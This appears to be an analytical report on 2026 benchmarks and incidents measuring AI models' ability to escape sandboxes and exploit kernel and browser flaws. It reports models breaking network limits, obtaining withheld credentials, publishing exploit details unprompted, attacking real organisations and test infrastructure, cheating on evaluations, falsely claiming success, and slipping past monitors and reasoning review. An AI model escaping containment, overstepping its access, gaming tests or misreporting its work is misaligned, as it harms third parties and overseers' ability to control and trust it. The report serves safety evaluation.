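|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% (76 of 90) | 100% (76 of 76) |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% (59 of 90) | 84% (59 of 70) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% (58 of 90) | 77% (58 of 75) |

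The paper lists 30 failed runs for GPT-5.4 Pro, 19 of which crashed, but its results for individual tasks imply only 28 failures. Without the crashed runs, the model's success rate would be between 85% and 87%.

Each of Mythos Preview's 90 runs ended with either the model escaping or the container crashing.

These results don't show that Mythos Preview can escape 100% of the time, because they leave out runs that crashed. Leaving out a run is fair when the interruption has nothing to do with the attempt. A power cut, for instance, would affect easy and hard tasks alike, so the remaining runs would still be a fair sample. But these crashes came from the attempts themselves. An attack on the kernel forces it into a state its developers never intended, where a small mistake can bring the machine down, so a crash is often a failed exploit.

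The adjusted figure can be misleading. At level 4, three of Mythos Preview's runs succeeded and seven crashed, so excluding the crashes gives it a perfect 3 of 3 on the two tasks where it had the most trouble. Excluding the crashes means assuming that those runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the other three, and nothing in the results supports that.

Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures partly for consistency, since a crashed run would have received the same score in the first round. They also argue that a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act.

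The first reason alone justifies the scores. The second is more debatable, because the benchmark otherwise ignores detection. Some real systems also restart failed containers automatically, which could give an agent another try. If the models got a fresh container after each crash, their escape rates would probably fall between or near the two percentages in each row. Testers could measure this by restoring the environment and letting the agent continue.

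Counting crashes as failures also leaves out the damage they do. An attack that crashes the shared kernel stops every other program on the machine.

### Why the crashes appeared only now

Marchand and colleagues think that each step an agent takes carries a small risk of a crash, so crashes become noticeable only in very long runs. If the risk per step is q, the chance of at least one crash in k steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With a risk of 0.1% per step, that is about 5% after 50 steps and 63% after 1,000. They also suggest that the weaker models of the first round rarely got as far as the complex attacks that cause crashes.

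The timing of the crashes favours the second explanation, at least for OpenAI's models. For each crashed run, the researchers recorded when the final unbroken series of failed commands began. The median was 4% of the way through the run's turns for GPT-5.4 Pro, 5% for GPT-5.5, 16% for Mythos Preview and 39% for Opus 4.6. If the risk were small and equal at every step, crashes should be spread throughout the runs, with a median near the middle. The early crashes suggest that certain attacks are dangerous whenever the agent tries them. However, these figures are shares of a run's turns, and 4% of a very long run can still be many steps.

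The figures also mean that in many crashed runs, models spent most of the run sending commands to an environment that could no longer respond, so the budget of 100 million tokens was of little use.

The first round had a milder form of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed that round's records and flagged cases where an agent had made its own task impossible, for example by deleting a critical file. These cases were concentrated among the smaller OpenAI models and the open-weight models, whereas the second round's crashes came from the strongest models of their time.

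### What the larger budget showed

The researchers extended the budget to see whether success rates would keep rising. On the easy tasks, the new models' rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, as in the first round, until they reached 100%. On the harder tasks, their rates levelled off.

Marchand and colleagues call this finding inconclusive because crashes largely caused the levelling off. A crashed run can no longer succeed, however many tokens remain, so each crash lowers the highest success rate a model can reach. Crashes explain all of the levelling off for Mythos Preview, because none of its runs failed for any other reason. A larger token budget would have left its score at 84% unless the extra tokens had prevented crashes.

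The results for the other models are less clear. Opus 4.6 had 11 runs that failed without crashing, and GPT-5.5 had 17. Some of these might have succeeded with an even larger budget. Others may have had no chance of success because the model lacked the necessary knowledge or stopped trying, as GPT-5.2 often did in the first round.

Results from a different kind of test suggest that the levelling off is not general. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on attacks against simulated networks, also with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more.

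The cost of such long runs is no longer trivial. At GPT-5.2's prices, 100 million input tokens would cost $175 without caching and $17.50 if the provider cached all of them. Many successful runs cost far less because they stop as soon as the agent submits the flag. But an attacker would also pay for failed runs, and so would have a reason to end an attempt once the container stops responding.

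## April to December 2026: harder tests and real breaches

After Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks at least once, the strongest models needed harder tests. Most of the harder tests published from April 2026 onwards start from a real flaw in a browser or kernel and measure whether a model can turn it into a working attack. Escaping a well-maintained container would require that skill, but in several of the tests a model succeeds without crossing any barrier. Over the same months, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. Some of those agents had got past a restriction, while others had used access that the testers left open.

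### Zero-days and a patched sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench has no task with a well-configured, fully patched container. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview briefly reports that outside testers tried something close to one with an early version of the model. They found that the model was highly capable of escaping its sandbox through known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it discovered no new exploit.

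This fits the conclusion Marchand and colleagues drew in March from much weaker models, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the success rate. It also does not say whether the sandbox was a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic describes the outside results as a lower bound because the model's performance was still improving at the token limit.

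Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days on its own in major operating systems and web browsers. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of thousands of these zero-days, as well as a Linux privilege escalation that bypassed one of the kernel's memory defences. These successes are compatible with the failure in the patched sandbox. Someone searching a whole operating system can use a flaw anywhere in it, whereas an agent in a container needs one in the parts of the kernel or runtime it can reach. The operator may also have blocked many of the system calls that lead to those parts.

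Anthropic has also measured how often its models find flaws without guidance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is public and has safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 is for selected partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model receives a fully patched open-source program and has to find a flaw and begin to exploit it. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects.

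Mythos 5 caused at least a memory-related crash on 80.0% of the targets and gained some ability to overwrite memory on 32.4%. It took control of the program on only 13 targets, or fewer than 2%. Mythos Preview's results were similar, at 76.7%, 31.1% and 12 targets. For both models, much work remained between crashing a program and taking control of it. Anthropic selected entry points that it already had inputs to crash, so the targets are not typical of all software, and some of the flaws the models found may not have been zero-days. The targets are also ordinary programs, so taking control of one does not get the model out of a sandbox.

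### What counts as success

Four other tests start from known flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8 and records how far a model gets through 16 steps. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test targets the equivalent part of an outdated version of Firefox. Jang and colleagues built KEX-bench from 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels.

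A browser has several barriers between a malicious web page and the computer. One of them, V8's heap sandbox, confines an attacker who has corrupted the engine's memory to one region of it. A browser also has a process sandbox, which restricts what the engine can do to the rest of the system. The tests differ in which barriers they include:

| Test | What counts as success | Barrier that a success crosses |
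|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, kernel tasks | Reading a flag that requires the kernel's own rights | A sandbox that relies on the kernel, as a container does |
| ExploitGym, V8 tasks | Running code with rights the attacker should not have | The heap sandbox, but only when the testers switch it on |
| ExploitGym, ordinary programs | The same | None |
| ExploitBench | Each of 16 steps, the last of which is running the attacker's own code | The heap sandbox, for the upper steps |
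| Firefox 147 | Reading a secret and copying it to another folder | None |
| KEX-bench | One building block of a kernel exploit | None |

None of the four requires a model to leave a browser's process sandbox or a virtual machine. ExploitGym's kernel tasks and KEX-bench run the vulnerable kernel in a virtual machine for safety, but a model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine at the end.

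### Kernel flaws

ExploitGym's kernel tasks are the closest of these to a container escape. The agent's process runs in a sandbox that limits its namespaces and capabilities, and it can't read the flag even if it is root within its own namespace. To read the flag, the agent has to escalate to kernel privileges and escape the sandbox.

Wang and colleagues gave each model one run of up to two hours per task, with two standard kernel defences switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks (11%, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17%), and Mythos Preview solved 12 (6%, 4 to 11%). None of the other five models solved more than one. Mythos Preview led on the whole benchmark, with 157 successes to GPT-5.5's 120, so its advantage came from ordinary programs and V8.

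The agents received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which is more help than SandboxEscapeBench gives. Their success rates were low for other reasons. Wang and colleagues reject a success if the agent only reproduced a public exploit, whereas an agent in SandboxEscapeBench may download one and adapt it. Some of ExploitGym's flaws may also be impossible to exploit, since the researchers don't have a working solution for every task. Kernels are also difficult targets because other programs constantly rearrange the kernel's memory, many attacks depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

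The scoring also understates how often models got out. A run counts only if an AI judge finds that the agent used the flaw it was given. Across all three kinds of software, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them came through some other flaw, as did 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. In a few runs the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the software for another. The scoring rule makes sense for comparing skill on a fixed set of flaws, but an escape through any flaw matters to an operator. Wang and colleagues don't break the flag counts down by kind of software, so the share of kernel runs that ended in any escape is unknown.

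They then repeated the successful runs with the defences switched on. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 8 of its 22 kernel tasks, Mythos Preview on 3 of its 12, and GPT-5.4 on the only one it had solved. The defences probably caused most of this drop, but chance may have contributed. If a model solves a task in half of its runs, it will fail half of the repeats that follow a success, even if nothing has changed. Repeating the same tasks with the defences off would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

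More time would probably have raised Mythos Preview's score. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, it kept solving tasks long after the two-hour mark, with no clear plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after 30 minutes.

Each KEX-bench task requires the model to produce only one building block of an attack, such as learning a secret kernel address, redirecting the kernel to a chosen location, or overwriting a particular piece of kernel memory. A full attack usually combines several of these, so the benchmark helps show which steps models find difficult. Jang and colleagues ran each of the 45 tasks once per model and setting, with a cap on the number of actions.

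| Strongest model (Claude Opus 4.6) | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Without a demonstration of the flaw | 14 of 25 (56%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| With a demonstration | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The models often crashed the kernel but could not control the result. Models have become much better at crashing software through known flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 did so for 83.8% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, compared with 20% for agents in the original CyberGym study. The difference between the Linux and Windows results is harder to interpret because the tasks, tools and limits on actions also differed.

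Jang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the tests with demonstrations. It averaged 41% on Linux but solved 21 of the 25 tasks (84%) at least once. An attacker who kept retrying would therefore succeed on about twice as many tasks as in an average run. The agent software also affected the results. With a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks using one agent program and 10 using another.

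KEX-bench appeared in September, but the strongest model it tested had already scored below Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench in the spring. Its results cover models from early 2026, and newer ones may well score higher.

### Browser engines

ExploitBench shows more clearly what happens at a barrier, because it has stages on both sides of the heap sandbox. V8's normal defences stay on. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, and can take up to 300 turns. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each stage at least once in three runs.

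| Model | Some control inside the heap sandbox | Some capability outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

To count in the middle column, a model only has to learn a memory address outside the sandbox. Even so, the four models from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Sonnet 4.6 got out using only 2 of the 51 flaws that had given them some control inside the sandbox, counting a flaw once for each model. Mythos Preview got out using 21 of its 35.

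Reminders to keep working raised the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but it got outside with only one. When GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, it ran its own code through one flaw. Lee and Brumley therefore attribute Mythos Preview's lead mainly to the model rather than the software around it.

Attack runs with Mythos Preview cost $204 each on average, while many of the early runs on SandboxEscapeBench cost about one dollar. For the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically succeeded in two of three runs.

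Mythos 5 went further and ran its own code for more than half of the 41 flaws. Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, because Anthropic gave it five runs per flaw and Mythos Preview only three. On another Anthropic measure, which uses three runs for both models, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the available steps with reminders to continue and Mythos Preview completed 69%, so there was probably some real improvement.

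In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 38 of the 185 V8 tasks with the defences off. When Wang and colleagues turned on the heap sandbox and memory address randomisation, it solved 17 of those again. GPT-5.5 repeated 3 of its 27 successes, and GPT-5.4 repeated none of its 15. Two independent groups therefore found that in spring 2026 Mythos Preview could often cross this barrier and its competitors rarely could.

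By November, open-weight models could do it too, at least on the easier flaws. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos Preview had used to run its own code in at least one setup. Under the benchmark's original rules, a run ends when the model stops issuing commands, and neither model managed to run its own code. More than 90% of their runs ended because the model stopped, often with most of the 2,000 available turns unused.

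Kang and colleagues then changed their software to tell the model to continue when it tries to stop. If at least 4 of its last 20 responses were attempts to stop, the software has the model write a summary and restart from it. The summary must label any claim that a step is impossible as unproven. With these changes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran its own code for 2 of the 21 flaws, at an average cost of about $3 per run, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did so for 5, at about $15 per run.

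These successes came from flaws that another model had already shown to be exploitable, so the rates for all 41 would probably be lower. But the experiment suggests that zeros in earlier tests may understate what models can do. GPT-5.2 also tended to stop early on SandboxEscapeBench, where automatic messages only told it to continue. Kang and colleagues got better results from their method than from reminders combined with ordinary summaries, which suggests that a model's own record of its failures can make it less likely to try again.

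The Firefox 147 test produced the highest scores but is the least relevant to escape. Anthropic removed the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences, and gave the models crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos 5 built a complete exploit in 221 of 250 runs (88.4%), Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. The 250 runs therefore measure how reliably a model can recognise and use a few exploitable flaws, and a confidence interval based on all 250 would make the result look more general than it is.

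The highest scores in these tests come from models running without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped every attack by GPT-5.5, usually before the agent's first action. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Ordinary customers would therefore find it much harder to get these models to carry out such attacks. But the developers' own staff and trusted testers often work with the filters off, and they were running the agents in most of the year's disclosed incidents.

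### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's network ranges, which it also used in 2025, measure how well an agent can move between machines by exploiting outdated software, incorrect settings and reused passwords. This is a different skill from escaping a container, which the agent may never have to do.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the private ranges that outside testers used before its release. It solved a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on an industrial control system. The ranges had no active defenders and little monitoring. AISI later found that Mythos 5 performed about as well, matching Mythos Preview on the corporate network. AISI has since added a similar range with some basic defences.

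### Barriers broken and access left open

The 2026 incidents took place on real networks. In each, an agent either got past a barrier that should have stopped it or used access that somebody had left open. Both can cause serious harm, but only getting past a barrier is evidence about an agent's ability to escape.

In the clearest breach, a simulated user told an early internal version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, sent the message, and then, without being asked, published details of its exploit on several obscure websites. Anthropic says the model did not show any ability to reach its own weights or the company's internal systems. The model broke a limit on network access, but Anthropic's account does not establish that it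 took control of the host.

Early versions of Mythos Preview also tried to get around their sandboxes or gain higher privileges while working on other tasks. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. These attempts are closer to unprompted escape than the better-known incident, because nobody had told the model to escape. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds during internal use, nearly all with early versions, but does not report the number of comparable sessions needed to calculate an escape rate.

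In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Like Mythos Preview when it was instructed to escape, the agent bypassed a network restriction, which an agent can do without reaching the host machine.

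The breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July seem to be cases of access left open. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models overcame the victims' defences, but the misconfiguration appears to have let them reach those organisations.

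AISI's case is more certain. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a network exercise in July, for which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In some runs, an error in the prompt had made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules, much as a broken container had left o1-preview with an impossible task in 2024. AISI does not consider the prompt error a full explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs with the correct instructions.

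AISI kept these agents in virtual machines and reports that none of them tried to break out. With no escapes in 122 runs, the 95% interval for the escape rate is 0 to 3%. That range applies only to runs like these, where the agents already had open internet access and so had little reason to attack the virtual machine.

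## How far the published measurements agree

Marchand and colleagues report three overall success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 (49%, 52% and 56%) in the revised version of their SandboxEscapeBench paper. The rates differ because of missing runs, an older set of results and a change in what counts as success. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the newer models had far more tokens and one model name can cover several versions.

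### Three success rates for Claude Opus 4.5

The researchers don't report the number of successes behind each rate. But a reader can usually calculate the counts from a rate and its Wilson interval, because the interval's width depends on the number of runs.

| Rate | Where it appears | Counts that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Discussion of the first-round results | 44 successes in 90 runs |
| 52% | Full table of results | 44 successes in 84 runs |
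| 56% | Comparison with Claude Mythos Preview | 10 of 18 tasks solved at least once |

The 49% is almost certainly left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 runs, with 30 successes at levels 1 and 2, 14 at level 3 and none at higher levels. The revised table also has 44 successes, but in 84 runs. It has two fewer successes at level 2, because two of the five runs of one task are missing, and two more at level 5.

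The text of the revised paper still reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, although its table gives Opus 4.5 a score of 14% at level 5. That statement matches the earlier version, which left those levels out of its tables because no model had solved anything there. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the two new successes, which may come from new runs that replaced interrupted ones. Both are at the task where Opus 4.5 had found an unintended route during development, but the researchers don't link the successes to that route. The 14% is therefore the least certain of the model's scores.

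The number of missing runs is also unclear. The researchers report that errors interrupted 13 of Opus 4.5's runs on nine tasks, but the intervals in the table imply six missing runs on five tasks. Some interrupted runs may have produced a score before they stopped. Four of the six missing runs are on tasks Opus 4.5 never solved, and two are on the level 2 task it always solved. If it had failed those four runs and succeeded in the other two, its mean success rate would be 51%.

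A few missing runs can reverse the order of two models with close scores. GPT-5 scores 50% and Opus 4.5 scores 49% in the text, but the table lists GPT-5 at 49% and Opus 4.5 at 52%. Both models have 44 successes in both places, so the results are no basis for ranking one above the other.

From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the mean success rate rose from 52% to 84%, a gain of 32 percentage points, and the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56% to 100%, a gain of 44 points. Either is a fair measure of the improvement, but comparing Opus 4.5's mean with Mythos Preview's 100% would mix the two and overstate the gain as 48 points.

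### Counts of false claims and refusals

The figures for how often models falsely claim success after failing agree less well. Claude Opus 4.5 read the records of failed runs and found such claims in 70% of DeepSeek-R1's, 30% of GPT-OSS-120B's and none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Marchand and colleagues also report an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, which found them in 87%, 67% and 7%, respectively.

The choice of judge can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1's average number of wrong flags per run also differs, at 12 in one analysis and 21 in the other, and a program can count those without judgement. The two analyses probably covered different runs. The samples were small, since each analysis used one run per model and task. Haiku 4.5's 7%, for example, would fit a single false claim in 14 failed runs. Both analyses still found that DeepSeek-R1 made false claims most often.

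The same count can also measure different things in different rounds. The researchers searched all the records for refusal-like wording and found it in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs and 36% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 was mostly refusing to do the task, but GPT-5.5 typically used such wording after it had crashed its environment and could no longer do anything, so the wording did not lower its score. The two percentages therefore don't show that the models were about equally unwilling to do the task.

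### Unequal token budgets

Marchand and colleagues used the same prompt and agent software in both rounds, but the improvement from 52% to 84% came with both a better model and a budget 40 times as large (100 million tokens per run instead of 2.5 million).

If each tenfold increase in the token budget adds b percentage points to the success rate, a fortyfold increase adds about 1.6b, because log₁₀(40) ≈ 1.6. If b were 20, the larger budget alone would explain the entire 32-point gain. The researchers did not run Opus 4.5 beyond 2.5 million tokens, so b is unknown for that model above that budget.

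There is some reason to think Opus 4.5 would have benefited from a larger budget. In its failed runs, it kept working until the budget ran out, and its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it what the weakness was. With a longer search, it might have found some of those weaknesses without help.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Most successful runs in the first round took fewer than 25 messages, although more than a tenth of Opus 4.5's successes took over 100. The newer models' success rates on hard tasks also levelled off, largely because of crashes, so the last part of their budget added little.

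The researchers' graphs of success against tokens allow a comparison at equal budgets in principle. Opus 4.5's 52% should be compared with the newer models' success rates at 2.5 million tokens. This should be a fair substitute for rerunning the models with a smaller budget, because the prompt doesn't mention a budget and a model therefore had no obvious reason to work differently when it had more tokens.

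However, the paper gives no numerical results for the newer models at 2.5 million tokens, and a rate read from a curve is only approximate. The researchers could resolve this without new runs by publishing the number of successes within 2.5 million tokens. To learn what the older models could do with 100 million tokens, someone would have to run them again.

Budgets are even harder to compare. ExploitGym gave each model two hours, ExploitBench gave it up to 300 turns, and SandboxEscapeBench counted tokens. A time limit favours models that respond quickly, while a turn limit favours those that do more in each turn, so two benchmarks could rank the same models differently even if their tasks were equally hard.

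### Different versions under one name

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and testers may receive an earlier one than customers do. Mythos Preview's scores on SandboxEscapeBench could come from either the early checkpoint or the April one, which Epoch AI describes as much stronger.

Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, while Anthropic reported that outside testers saw an early version find no new exploit in a properly configured, patched sandbox. The two results could come from different checkpoints, and the stronger one might have found an exploit in the patched sandbox. The results therefore don't establish that a model can be very good at exploiting the benchmark's planted weaknesses and still be unable to leave a well-maintained sandbox, though that may be true.

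Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 varies widely between benchmarks, and some of the variation may come from the checkpoint each team received. Open-weight models are easier to identify, because anyone can download the exact version. Marchand and colleagues list theirs as "deepseek-r1-0528", DeepSeek's May 2025 update, so their scores don't apply to the original DeepSeek-R1 from January of that year.

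The settings used in a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model checkpoint. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks without OpenAI's default filters and none with them.

### Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests

A score can also be misleading if the model reached the flag by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how often models try to do this without being prompted to. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules.

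AISI used a language model to read the record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and flag attempts to cheat. It refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each. The intervals and run counts in the next table are calculated from those rates.

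| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67) | 11 to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% (60) | 10 to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% (54) | 9 to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% (43) | 7 to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% (37) | 6 to 11% |

GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat more often than Mythos Preview, but the results don't clearly separate models next to each other in the table. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability and suspects that the details of training matter more. Mythos Preview, the strongest of the models on SandboxEscapeBench, had the lowest rate of attempted cheating.

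These rates count several kinds of attempted cheating, so they do not measure how often models escape unprompted. Some attempts, such as searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer, do not require leaving a container. The closest to an unprompted escape were attempts to attack, or gain higher privileges on, a system that was not the target, sometimes the one the model was running on. AISI charts the different kinds of cheating, but its text gives no separate rate for attacks on the model's own system.

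The most serious case, like the o1-preview incident, began with a task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

In the institute's separate incident report, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a network exercise (8%), a rate similar to the cheating study's. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the incident report covers actions against real people or organisations, while the cheating study also includes things like looking up an answer.

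The Next Web also reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during internal use, outside formal testing, and posted results to a public code repository that was off limits. This is further evidence that models sometimes break rules in ordinary work, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

### What a check of the records can miss

AISI says its staff manually review the records behind all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated in them undetected. If that is right, attempts to cheat have not raised the published scores. Even if every detected attempt had led to an undeserved success, the mean success rates would have been too high by at most 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

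The review may not have caught all successful cheating. Both the staff and the monitor could miss a shortcut that looks like an ordinary solution, which would make the cheating rates too low and the scores too high.

Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

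Reading a model's reasoning has similar limits. Models often cheated without mentioning it first, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Opus 4.7 determines when to write out its reasoning and rarely did so for the actions that the monitor flagged. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

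AISI warns that these methods may become less effective as models grow more capable. It also says cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem extends beyond AISI's own tests.

The SandboxEscapeBench prompt permits the model to do anything necessary to escape, so an unintended route breaks no rule, though it can still distort the scores by difficulty level. Marchand and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to review the records automatically, but it sometimes declined to classify one. This happened most often when the task involved an exploit it considered harmful, which is where the review was most needed. The detailed results cover only the nine models of the first round. A published review of the second-round models' successes would be more useful, because those models are stronger and were better able to find unintended routes.

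ExploitGym suggests that unintended routes can be common. Mythos Preview got about 31% of its flags through a flaw other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 got about 43% of its flags that way. Those percentages don't apply to SandboxEscapeBench, where the researchers closed the extra routes they knew about.

### Repeating the benchmark

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench and scored all 13 models in their tables. Ten of the paper's eleven authors are from AISI, so further results from the institute would not be an independent check. The tasks are public, so another team can repeat the test.

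The existing results give a rough idea of how closely a repeat should match them. If a model solves a task with probability p, the number of successes in five runs has a variance of 5p(1 − p). The variance is zero for a task the model always or never solves and largest for one it solves half the time. Adding the variances for all 18 tasks gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for Opus 4.5's overall rate and 3 for Mythos Preview's.

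A second team that tested the same Mythos Preview checkpoint and found a rate of 80% would therefore have confirmed the result. A rate of 70% would suggest a difference in setup, such as the reasoning setting or how easily the environment crashes. This calculation probably understates the real variation somewhat, because five successes in five runs don't prove that a model always succeeds.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

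Other benchmarks provide a looser check because they measure different things, but they can still show whether the same model comes out ahead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both have scores on three relevant benchmarks. For ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the table uses the versions described earlier, without the extra defences or reminders.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench, all tasks | 84% (76 of 90 runs) | 64% (58 of 90) |
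| SandboxEscapeBench, five kernel flaws | 84% (21 of 25 runs) | 64% (16 of 25) |
| ExploitGym, all tasks | 17% (157 of 898 tasks) | 13% (120 of 898) |
| ExploitGym, kernel tasks | 6% (12 of 193 tasks) | 11% (22 of 193) |
| ExploitBench, running its own code | 44% (18 of 41 flaws) | 0% (0 of 41) |

Mythos Preview scored higher overall on all three benchmarks, but the size of its lead varied. On kernel flaws, the order of the two models differed between SandboxEscapeBench and ExploitGym. Chance could explain the reversal, because the models' 95% intervals overlap on both sets of kernel tasks (65 to 94% and 45 to 80% on SandboxEscapeBench, 4 to 11% and 8 to 17% on ExploitGym).

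Both models did much better on SandboxEscapeBench's kernel flaws than on ExploitGym's, and chance can't explain the difference. ExploitGym's stricter rules on using public exploits are a more likely reason. A success rate for "kernel exploits" is therefore of little use without a description of the test.

SandboxBench and SandboxEscapeBench agree on the easier escapes, as both show that GPT-5 could exploit common configuration mistakes. It solved five of the seven SandboxBench challenges that had a planted weakness, though with hints, and escaped in 98% of its runs against misconfigurations on SandboxEscapeBench.

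### Similar names, different measurements

Results from SandboxEval and RedCode can neither confirm nor contradict an escape rate. SandboxEval tests the software that runs models' code, so a poor result is a reason to repair that software but does not show that any particular model can escape. A model could do badly on RedCode because it readily follows dangerous instructions, yet lack the skill to escape a container.

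Scores from SandboxBench and AgentEscapeBench are not interchangeable with those from SandboxEscapeBench. All three benchmarks concern escapes, but SandboxBench has a stricter criterion for success and AgentEscapeBench covers additional barriers.

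## What can be extrapolated from these results

Direct scores for container escape cover only models released within a period of less than a year. The oldest model in the tables of Marchand and colleagues is the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, and the newest are Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. No model from 2024 has a score on SandboxEscapeBench. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a longer period for simulated network attacks, comparing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

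### A line through two models

Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, succeeded in 44 of 84 runs (52%). Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 76 of 90 (84%). The success rate rose 32 points in the 134 days between these dates. It cannot keep rising at that pace for another 134 days, because it would reach 117%.

Forecasters avoid predicting success rates above 100% by working with odds, the number of successes per failure. If p is the success rate, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 90% has 2.2, and a rate of 99% has 4.6. Equal steps up this scale bring the rate closer to 100% but never past it. Government testers at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use a similar scale for cyber skill in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*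 (2026), where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.
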